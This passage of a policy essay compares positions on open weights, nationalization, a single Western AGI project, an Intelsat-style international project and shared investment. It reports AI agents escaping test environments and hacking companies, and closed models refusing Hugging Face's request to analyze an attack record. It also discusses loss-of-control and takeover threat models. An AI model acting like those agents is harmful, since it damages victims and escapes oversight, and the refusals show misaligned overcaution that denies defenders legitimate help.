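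Because there were several American developers, users could switch to OpenAI's models, which the order left available. If the department had sent the same letter to every American company, users could have turned only to foreign models and weights already in circulation. An independent company could also dispute the evidence in public and test rival models to support its argument. A single government project would have had no independent owner to object and, if it had a monopoly, no comparable models to test.

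## How people with similar risk estimates reach opposite conclusions

Less than a month after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a ban on Chinese models with a small group of advisers (Forlini 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones. Nearly all American AI companies objected to a ban, but they gave different reasons, and their views of the danger from AI don't explain those differences.

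### The open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models or restrict them prematurely. Twenty-five companies and groups signed at launch, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest names missing, were the leaders in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown.

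OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By August 3, the copy on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceX but not Anthropic. Musk has put the risk of catastrophe from AI as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That five-point difference can hardly explain why SpaceX signed and Anthropic didn't.

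Amodei replied on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He conceded that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it wouldn't stop misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He also agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

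He also asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means using those models' outputs to train their own. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to undergo safety testing.

### What the two sides dispute

Both sides accept that nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published. The signatories call the risks of open weights "real and distinct" and say that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Amodei says it is also very hard to put safeguards on an open model or monitor its use.

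The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about what has to happen before anyone restricts a model. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for tests is worthwhile only if the danger is likely enough, so they may disagree partly about how likely the next model is to be dangerous. The letter doesn't estimate that likelihood.

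The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the signatories also favor rigorous evaluation, and Amodei says some in the industry have proposed testing the most capable models whether they are open or closed. Much depends on what happens when a model fails the test. Suppose a model can help design a pandemic virus. If a company only sells access to the model, it can block those requests, and the model may pass. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the open version should fail. A test that applies the same standard to both versions could therefore rule out open release above some level of capability, even though its supporters oppose banning open weights as a category. Amodei would let the test results decide whether that happens, and mentions research on modular training that might make open models safer.

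The signatories argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that same month illustrates their point. OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked several companies, including Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the records of the attack, closed commercial models refused on security grounds. The company used open models on its own computers instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

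The incident also supports the other side. The agents that did the damage ran on models whose developer could pause them, and nobody could do that for thousands of downloaded copies. A closed developer could also solve the refusal problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But those defenders would depend on the developer and its government, and in June they lost access to Mythos 5 within hours.

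The signatories argue more generally that if advanced AI is available only through a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when it goes wrong. Amodei's reply doesn't address this. Open weights protect customers from a supplier that raises its prices, shuts down or is ordered to suspend service, but not from a flaw in the weights, which every copy shares and which a closed developer could fix for all its customers at once.

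Amodei's strongest example is biology, which the letter doesn't mention. He worries that a capable enough model could help people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Two people can agree on how publishing a model would affect software and biological attacks and still disagree about whether to publish it. Suppose publication would raise the damage attackers attempt by half, and defenders who have the model could prevent 40% of that damage in software but only 5% in biology. If each kind of attack now causes a loss of 100 a year, attempted damage would rise to 150, and the loss would become 90 in software and 142.5 in biology. Publishing the model would reduce total damage if biological attacks would otherwise cause less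 than about a quarter as much harm as software attacks. Someone who pictures stolen data and someone who pictures a pandemic will estimate that ratio very differently.

Amodei says he worries less about misuse than about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI and using it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to that danger because the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He therefore puts chips first on his list. Limiting chips reduces the number of countries that can build frontier models, so his program would make development more centralized internationally, even though he opposes a ban on open weights.

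### Altman's "narrow middle path"

Sam Altman fears both of the catastrophes that lead people to opposite conclusions about centralizing AI development. In September 2026, he said AI progress could go very badly in two ways: humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He wants a "narrow middle path" that avoids both.

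Altman had already argued that one fear can make the other come true. In an August interview, he said that some people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they want to trade a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, reads this as a veiled reference to Amodei. Altman doesn't oppose all government involvement. He has welcomed a federal safety framework, according to *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on competing labs fits the same position.

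A simple model shows how a few developers could be safer than one or many. Suppose each frontier developer adds 2 percentage points to the risk of losing control, and the risk that someone seizes lasting power is 32% divided by the number of developers. The sum of the two risks is lowest with four developers, at 16%, compared with 34% for either one or sixteen.

If both risks are half as large, the total falls but four is still the best number of developers. The best number depends on the ratio between the risks, so believing that both are larger by the same factor doesn't change it. Better alignment research raises it by reducing how much each developer adds to the risk of losing control. If each adds only half a point, the best number rises to eight. If each adds 8 points, it falls to two.

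Having a few developers can also be riskier than having one or many. Suppose a lone developer has a 5% chance of losing control, but a race raises the chance to 30%, however many developers take part. With the same risk of a power seizure as before, the total risk is 37% for one developer, 46% for two and 32% for sixteen. Having two developers creates the full danger of a race but gives little protection against a power seizure. Altman's path therefore depends on the risk of losing control growing gradually as developers join, or on an agreement that stops them from racing.

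### Other people who expect extreme outcomes

Published risk estimates are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human influence or some other catastrophe. Sources also differ on the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Axios gives it as 10% to 20%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) as about 50%. Differences of a few points between people therefore mean very little, but the difference between 10% and 95% matters.

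Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, puts the risk of extinction above 95%. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for an international halt. If the risk is that high no matter who builds it, the number of builders is nearly irrelevant. Such a high estimate also makes who holds power afterwards seem less urgent. Suppose a reform would cut the chance of permanent dictatorship, if humanity survives, from 50% to 10%. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the reform lowers the overall chance of dictatorship by 36 percentage points. If the risk is 95%, the reform lowers it by only 2, because humanity survives in only 5% of cases.

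A high enough risk estimate favors not building, but only if combined with the beliefs that no available structure would be much safer than another and that a halt could work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has given a risk estimate above 80% and reached a different conclusion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country that tried to monopolize superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. They wanted major powers to deter one another from trying, while keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists. Their case depends on rivals being able to detect a project in time and damage it without starting a war.

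Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also fears both loss of control and abuse of power. In 2023 he proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories, under international oversight, that would work on defenses against AI that escapes control. With several laboratories, the failure or capture of one need not be disastrous, but the proposal is still far from open release. It depends on governments being able to oversee the laboratories without taking them over, whereas Buterin's d/acc program, which would put defensive technology in many hands, depends on defenses keeping up with attacks.

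Advocates of nationalization start from distrust of AI companies' current owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs. The article cites Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. But Ackerman suspects such warnings may be marketing, and says outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

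Ackerman's position is less inconsistent than it sounds, because there is reason to distrust the owners either way. If the warnings are true, the owners are taking unacceptable risks, and if they are false, the owners are deceiving the public. The argument therefore doesn't depend on believing that AI outcomes will be extreme, but it does depend on the government being a better owner. Someone who starts from the same comparison with weapons of mass destruction but thinks a president could use a nationalized company to stay in power will reach the opposite conclusion.

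Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of each large AI company and, separately, for a ban on superintelligence. Half-ownership wouldn't reduce the number of companies, but it would give one shareholder a voice in all of them. The government would also profit from their growth, which could weaken its interest in enforcing the ban.

| Who | Stated risk | Preferred structure | Premise that connects them |
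|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Competing companies under mandatory testing, with advanced chips kept from authoritarian states | Attackers may gain more than defenders, and an authoritarian lead would be worse than an American one |
| Altman | Names loss of control and concentrated power | Several labs under shared limits, with wide access | Neither an AI nor a small group should gain too much control |
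| Buterin | A dominant AI could destroy humanity | Many independent holders of defensive technology | Defenses can improve as quickly as attacks |
| Bengio | Loss of control and abuse of power | A network of nonprofit labs under international oversight | No single lab is safe enough to rely on |
| Hendrycks | Above 80% | Rival powers that deter one another from seeking a monopoly | A bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage |
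| Yudkowsky and Soares | Above 95% (Yudkowsky) | Nobody builds superintelligence | No builder knows how to control it |
| Ackerman | Cites more than 10%, but suspects exaggeration | Public ownership of AI companies | Private owners can't be trusted with such power |

The premises in the last column cover different subjects, including technology, foreign governments and the character of company owners. Evidence could change some of these positions without changing anyone's estimate of the overall risk. For instance, a cheap and effective defense against engineered viruses would weaken Amodei's case for restricting the most capable open models, but not his case for keeping chips from China.

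Even people who accept the same estimate and work at the same company can act differently. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed the warning but stayed. That same week, Paul Christiano, who has put the risk at 46%, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, although he expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment. People who stay or join must think the good they can do from the inside outweighs whatever they add to the race.

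### People who doubt the extreme premise

Even if believing that AI outcomes will be extreme doesn't settle whether development should be centralized or distributed, rejecting that belief might. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies has less reason to fear a lone dictator or a lone terrorist, and could leave development to the market.

Adam Thierer takes roughly this view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings similar arguments for central control. He opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which companies try many ideas and customers reveal which ones work. A government that owned part of the industry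 would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. For particular problems, he prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

This is a good argument when failures are small and the best attempt decides the outcome. If one failure could kill everyone, the worst attempt would decide it, so Thierer's conclusion depends on such failures being very unlikely. His examples of past communications technologies are reasonable evidence for someone who thinks AI resembles them, but they can't show that it does.

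Some people argue for central control without appealing to extinction. In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) agrees that AI is vital but wants the state to act as a referee and set up protected environments where companies can test new tools. Such disagreements resemble older ones about who should own other important industries. A person might favor public ownership to share the profits or keep an essential service running, while thinking that AI takeover is science fiction.

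Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a more unusual position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, rather than a separate species. The three now expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they argue that the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organizations can adapt than on how fast capabilities improve.

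Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main illustration. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Some people conclude that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and others that the obstacles should stay as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether testing can become faster without becoming less safe. They also note that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share the assumption that AI's capabilities will determine what happens to everyone else. The executives conclude that AI will soon bring a century of progress, and the critics that somebody must slow it down.

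Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is more a forecast than a recommendation. This leads them to put less weight on preventing the spread of AI and more on making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defense. Someone with the same view of bottlenecks could still favor restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

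Kapoor and colleagues' position, like Toner's plan for adaptation, is weakest against an attack that does its damage before institutions can respond. Slow hospitals may delay the benefits of a new drug without delaying the spread of a virus. If such bottlenecks slow defenders more than attackers, they are a reason to expect worse outcomes from wide access, even though they make sudden transformation less likely. The position therefore depends on resilience improving considerably, and Kapoor and colleagues don't assume it will without institutional reform.

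### What surveys have measured

Few people take part in these debates, and they are unusually outspoken. Surveys could show whether others who expect extreme outcomes tend to favor either centralized or distributed development, but researchers would have to ask the same respondents about both the outcomes they expect and the structure they prefer.

The best-known survey of risk estimates, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction within a century was 14.4%, but the median for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was about 5%, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. An average so far above the median means a minority gave very high estimates.

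O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize asking researchers for a probability because it treats them as if they could foresee the future. They emailed 99,516 researchers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 3.9% named the concentration of power, 4% named alignment and control, and 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer.

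The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Asking researchers for their greatest worry also can't show which fears they hold together, since one who answered "power concentration" may think extinction is likely too. Both surveys are also dated, because researchers answered them long before AI agents broke out of test environments or the extinction debate reached the general public.

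O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues that comes closer to measuring the belief that AI outcomes will be extreme. Of the 2,352 AI scientists surveyed, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. But people can see both without thinking that moderate outcomes are unlikely. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts found that they were more optimistic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. So the less fearful group, taken as a whole, didn't show less support for control, though regulation is compatible with any number of developers.

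*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the smallest of the surveys and the most relevant to concentrated power, reports answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Forty-three of the 59 wanted their field to devote more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by AI itself, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

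These priorities don't amount to a preference for open development. A person who fears a coup might want more developers, or might want one project with better safeguards. The respondents were judging where an extra dollar or worker would help most, and they may have thought that work on AI takeover already had plenty of both. The organizers had also chosen the attendees for their interest in existential risk. One critic complained that the attendees came mostly from a single intellectual circle and that widely read memos had promoted the danger of human takeover beforehand. An organizer replied that the influence was probably smaller than the critic suggested.

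In the summit survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. None of these surveys reports a correlation between people's risk estimates and their views on open or centralized development.

Risk estimates and preferred development structure could be related even if the correlation between them is near zero. Suppose 100 people rate their preferred structure from −10 (a single controller) to +10 (open release). Fifty think the risk is low and answer 0. The other fifty think it is high, and 25 of them answer −8 while 25 answer +8. Both groups average 0, so the correlation is zero, but everyone with a strong opinion is in the high-risk group. If extreme stakes mainly make people care more about the question, a survey would have to measure how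 strongly respondents hold their preferences as well as which side they favor.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look them up. Either way, people can't determine whether a government would abuse a monopoly on AI just by learning more about alignment.

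### Commercial and national interest

A simpler explanation for the July dispute is that companies favor whatever makes them money. Axios observed at the time that a company's source of income can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so every additional model brings it more customers. Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run, and free alternatives could reduce its profits just as it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

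Forlini applies the same suspicion to the signatories. Nvidia sells huge numbers of chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, but both are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would welcome price pressure from Chinese models, its president told Forlini. Nvidia and Replit would both have good reason to sign whether or not open weights make anyone safer.

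The explanation works less well for OpenAI and Google. They sell closed models just as Anthropic does, so they had the same financial reason not to sign, and on the first day it seemed to keep them off the list. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depended on. Forlini suggests another motive for OpenAI, which had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and may not want officials deciding which models companies can offer. That is plausible, but if a company has commercial motives both for signing and for not signing, commercial interest can explain either choice after the fact and doesn't predict much beforehand.

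Signing the letter also required little of the signatories, who asked policymakers not to restrict open weights but didn't commit to publishing any models themselves. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. Altman's 2022 email shows that a closed developer can even see a modest open release as a way to discourage competitors.

A fairer test is how much more likely each company would be to take its position if it believed what it says. Suppose Nvidia would be 95% likely to sign if it thought open weights helped defenders, and 90% likely if it didn't. An outsider who began at 50% on whether Nvidia believes this should move only to 51% after seeing the signature. If the figures for a company that sells closed models were 60% and 20%, its signature should move the outsider to 75%. But signing is easy, which would bring the 60% and 20% closer together, so OpenAI's signature is probably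 weaker evidence than that.

By the same test, Amodei's opposition to a ban is somewhat informative, because a ban would have helped Anthropic. It is weaker evidence than it would have been a week earlier, before critics accused the company of wanting one. Outsiders can learn less from his other requests. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, but a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. The proposals Amodei welcomes would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, which partly answers this objection.

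Restricting open models wouldn't necessarily make closed developers richer. Axios pointed out that it could raise the cost of AI and limit adoption, which might also hurt the leading labs. A company can therefore misjudge which policy is in its interest, and an outsider who tries to infer the company's beliefs from its profits can misjudge both its interest and its beliefs.

Both sides appeal to national interest. The signatories argue that the United States will lead if open American models spread through its economy. Amodei argues that it will lead if China can't get American chips. Both assume that American leadership is good, so that premise can't explain their disagreement, but people elsewhere may not accept it. The signatories say that open weights let organizations control their own data and avoid depending on a single provider. A government in Europe or Asia could use the same reasoning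 to choose a downloadable Chinese model over an American service that the US government can cut off.

Amodei's plan has the opposite problem. He says safety testing would have to be global to work, so it would need the agreement of the Chinese government, from which he wants to withhold chips. He thinks limited cooperation on preventing biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. He may be right, but Chinese officials have reason to ask whether an American safety proposal is meant to keep them behind.

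A company's interests are a reason to discount what it says about its motives, but a much weaker reason to discount evidence that others can check. Hugging Face sells services built around open models, and it signed the letter on the first day. But closed models did refuse to help it investigate a break-in, and anyone who wants to restrict open weights needs to address that.

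## Arrangements between one controller and open release

People who want to restrict open weights can support arrangements other than a single controller. Governments could found an international project, put competing companies under one regulator, or halt development altogether, and people who expect extreme outcomes have drafted plans for each of these. The simplest version of the choice is whether the West should have one frontier project or several. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, where "Western" mostly means American. They call development centralized only if a single organization does the pretraining, the long first stage that produces a general model, so several companies under strict regulation don't count as centralized.

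### One Western project or several

A merger would end the race among American companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this would help less than it seems, because teams inside one project could still compete, and a regulator could restrain the companies without merging them. A merger would also remove rivals' reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. If the crucial safety work requires a nine-month pause and the United States is only six months ahead, it would fall behind by pausing. If pooling every company's chips stretched the lead to 12 months, the country could pause and still be three months ahead, so speeding up early could allow more caution later.

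But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American project would probably also become more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. If all this took away four of the six months the merger had added, the lead would be eight months, again too short for a nine-month pause. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might refuse to pause even if the lead were long enough.

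A commenter on the note's LessWrong post asked why a merger would provoke China, since a model with the same abilities is equally worth stealing whoever builds it. Forethought answered that pooling a whole industry's resources would itself signal that the government considers AGI decisive and intends to get there first. The signal would be less alarming if the merger were meant to improve safety, but Forethought thinks beating China is the more likely motive.

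It is also unclear whether centralizing would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It might not be a smaller target, since merging three companies with 100 employees each into one project with 1,000 would give spies more people to recruit. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to be better at keeping model weights from terrorists and weaker states than at keeping them from China, which would have both the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

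They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove Western rivals that could expose secret loyalties, and it would bring the project closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to several. They therefore think a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they stress that the answer is very unclear.

Careful design could make a single project safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends specialized internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power. Internal auditors could catch a disloyal engineer but would protect much less against the leaders who appoint them.

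### If AI takeover is the bigger danger

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. They say they haven't modeled the trade-off between that risk and concentrated power. One commenter thought their whole conclusion depended on the low estimate, because the question of who controls an AI matters only if somebody controls it.

A rough calculation supports the commenter. It assumes that merging several projects into one would cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship, if people keep control of AI, from 5% to 10%. If the takeover risk with several projects is 8%, the total risk of takeover or dictatorship is 12.6% with several projects and 15.4% with one. If the takeover risk with several projects is 40%, the total is 43% with several and 37% with one, so merging is safer. The total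 risk is the same either way when the takeover risk with several projects is about 18%.

This assumes that a merger reduces the risk of takeover. If a merger also sped up the race with China enough to cancel that benefit, several projects would be safer at any probability of takeover short of certainty. Forethought gave roughly this reply. A high risk estimate therefore favors a merger only for someone who also believes that China's reaction would be mild.

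Another commenter argued that additional projects are dangerous even if nobody races, because each new AI could turn out to be misaligned. Having an aligned AI three months earlier may not protect people from a misaligned one, because destruction is easier than defense. Forethought replied that one responsible lab could protect everyone. The lab might find a way to align AI and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that scheme for power, which would alarm all other developers and their regulators.

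The two sides disagree about whether the best or the worst project decides the outcome, and the answer may change over time. In a note, Forethought expected one good lab to matter more for the next few years, but thought one bad lab could matter more once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. A later commenter, apparently one of the note's authors, preferred two projects to either one or six, after conversations that had made them more worried about racing.

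Another disadvantage of having more projects is the added risk of theft. If thieves had a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights, one commenter guessed, three projects might each face a 33% chance because the thieves would have to divide their efforts. The chance of at least one theft would then be 70%. Three projects would be as secure as one only if each kept its own risk to about 21%. Forethought expected that the US government could provide very strong security for two to five projects.

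Some commenters also expected a merger to slow progress considerably. They saw this as an advantage because it would leave more time for alignment research, while Forethought had listed it as a drawback because it would shrink the lead over China. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about single projects, concedes that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

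Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either structure is larger than the difference between the two structures. If they are right, much depends on the details of the design, such as who can approve a training run and what happens if the strongest member breaks the rules.

### An international project modeled on Intelsat

An international project would try to get the benefits of a monopoly without giving one country that monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its plan on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites.

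The United States could have built that network alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries' consent for ground stations. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions required another 12.5%, so it still needed some European support. Private companies competed for the technical work, and the network reached every continent in 1969. The United States had secured these favorable terms by promising to renegotiate them later, and from 1973 new agreements limited it to 40% of the votes.

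The AGI project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do it inside. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

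Technical measures would back up the voting rules. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them so that unlocking them required at least six founders. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all trade related to AI.

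The voting rules might let the United States hold more than two-thirds of the vote. Members would get votes in proportion to the shares they bought, but companies could buy some of the 23% left for newcomers without getting votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise from 52% to 67.5%. The six-founder rule would then be the only check on the United States, unless the treaty fixed its voting share at 52%.

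A harder problem is that the United States could break the rules and seize the data centers on its own territory. Forethought also acknowledges that the United States might never agree to let other countries hold shutdown switches. A milder alternative would let each founder destroy only the chips it owns. That would deter theft of the whole project, but a government willing to break the treaty would keep its own chips.

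China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as one. China might prefer to build its own AGI. The Soviet Union answered Intelsat with a rival network that stayed small and did little harm, but even a small rival AI project could cause a global catastrophe.

Intelsat also gave its members all the technical information, which would be reckless for AI. Participants in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested remedies that included limiting membership, setting strict security rules for contractors, and giving founding members only encrypted pieces of the weights. Even with these measures, adding members would give spies more places to look.

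The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would be temporary, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids locking in today's balance of votes, but postponing the negotiation is riskier than it was for satellites. By the time members negotiated, the project might have an AI that makes some of them far more powerful than others, and whoever controlled the data centers would have little reason to make concessions.

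Will MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the proposal, tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, and that automated AI research will speed up progress less than he had expected. Either would make a monopoly less valuable, because its main purpose is to provide time for safety work during very rapid progress. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a narrower project that would limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting.

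### Open global investment

Private companies could remain in charge but have owners all over the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which one or more AGI companies sell shares to anyone, including citizens and governments of rival countries. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block dangerous products. It would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

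Managers would run each company, and shareholders would influence them through their votes. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. A government that wanted only one could refuse to license the others or help the favored company buy them. To make its promises more credible, the host government could let the company put data centers abroad. It could also let other countries hold digital keys, so that the computers run only while enough of those countries consent.

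The main attraction of shared ownership is that rivals would lose less if they came second. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American company would share in its profits, which counts as lower hostility in the race model. If hostility among five teams fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the risk of disaster in the earlier example would fall from 60% to 50%. Bostrom doesn't expect owning shares to make China abandon its own projects now, but he thinks it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

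Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than nationalization. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, for perfect equality, to almost 1, when one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 if Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal.

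Control could be much less equal than ownership. In Bostrom's example, whose numbers are only illustrative, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If these founders' shares made up 1% of the total and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting power should ideally be widespread too, but founders have an obvious reason to resist that.

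*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarizes the main objections. One is that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise to respect property rights. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government can take control of an AI product without taking anyone's shares. Bostrom's plan would allow such orders because the host government keeps its power to block unsafe products.

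Critics also say the plan does too little about rogue AI and doesn't lead toward a pause. Bostrom answers that governments could add safety measures, though he accepts that a pause would fit better with a different proposal. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the plan rewards early investors and lab leaders for increasing existential risk. Bostrom thinks it is better to criticize such people morally than to confiscate their gains.

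Wide ownership could also make it harder to slow down AI development. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose a seizure of the company. But the same people would lose money if a regulator halted a profitable training run, and they could use the same influence to fight the halt.

### Several developers with common tests and graded access

A public body could instead control the riskiest steps while several companies keep building AI. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing is one version. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Under graded access, a model's test results would also determine who gets it. The public might use a powerful model on the developer's computers, vetted defenders might get a version with fewer safeguards, and only models that pass the strictest tests would be released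 with open weights.

An approval rule can correct the unilateralist's curse without merging the developers. In the earlier example, at least one of five developers wrongly goes ahead 58% of the time. If one equally accurate and independent regulator must also approve, the figure falls to 9%, though the regulator also blocks 16% of good initiatives. If the regulator is a board of five that votes by majority, bad initiatives go ahead 2% of the time and good ones 97%. These figures are optimistic, because a regulator that relies on the developers' own tests will share some of their errors.

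Other rules could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead. A leader whose best model nobody can match could keep that model for itself and sell older ones at high prices. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

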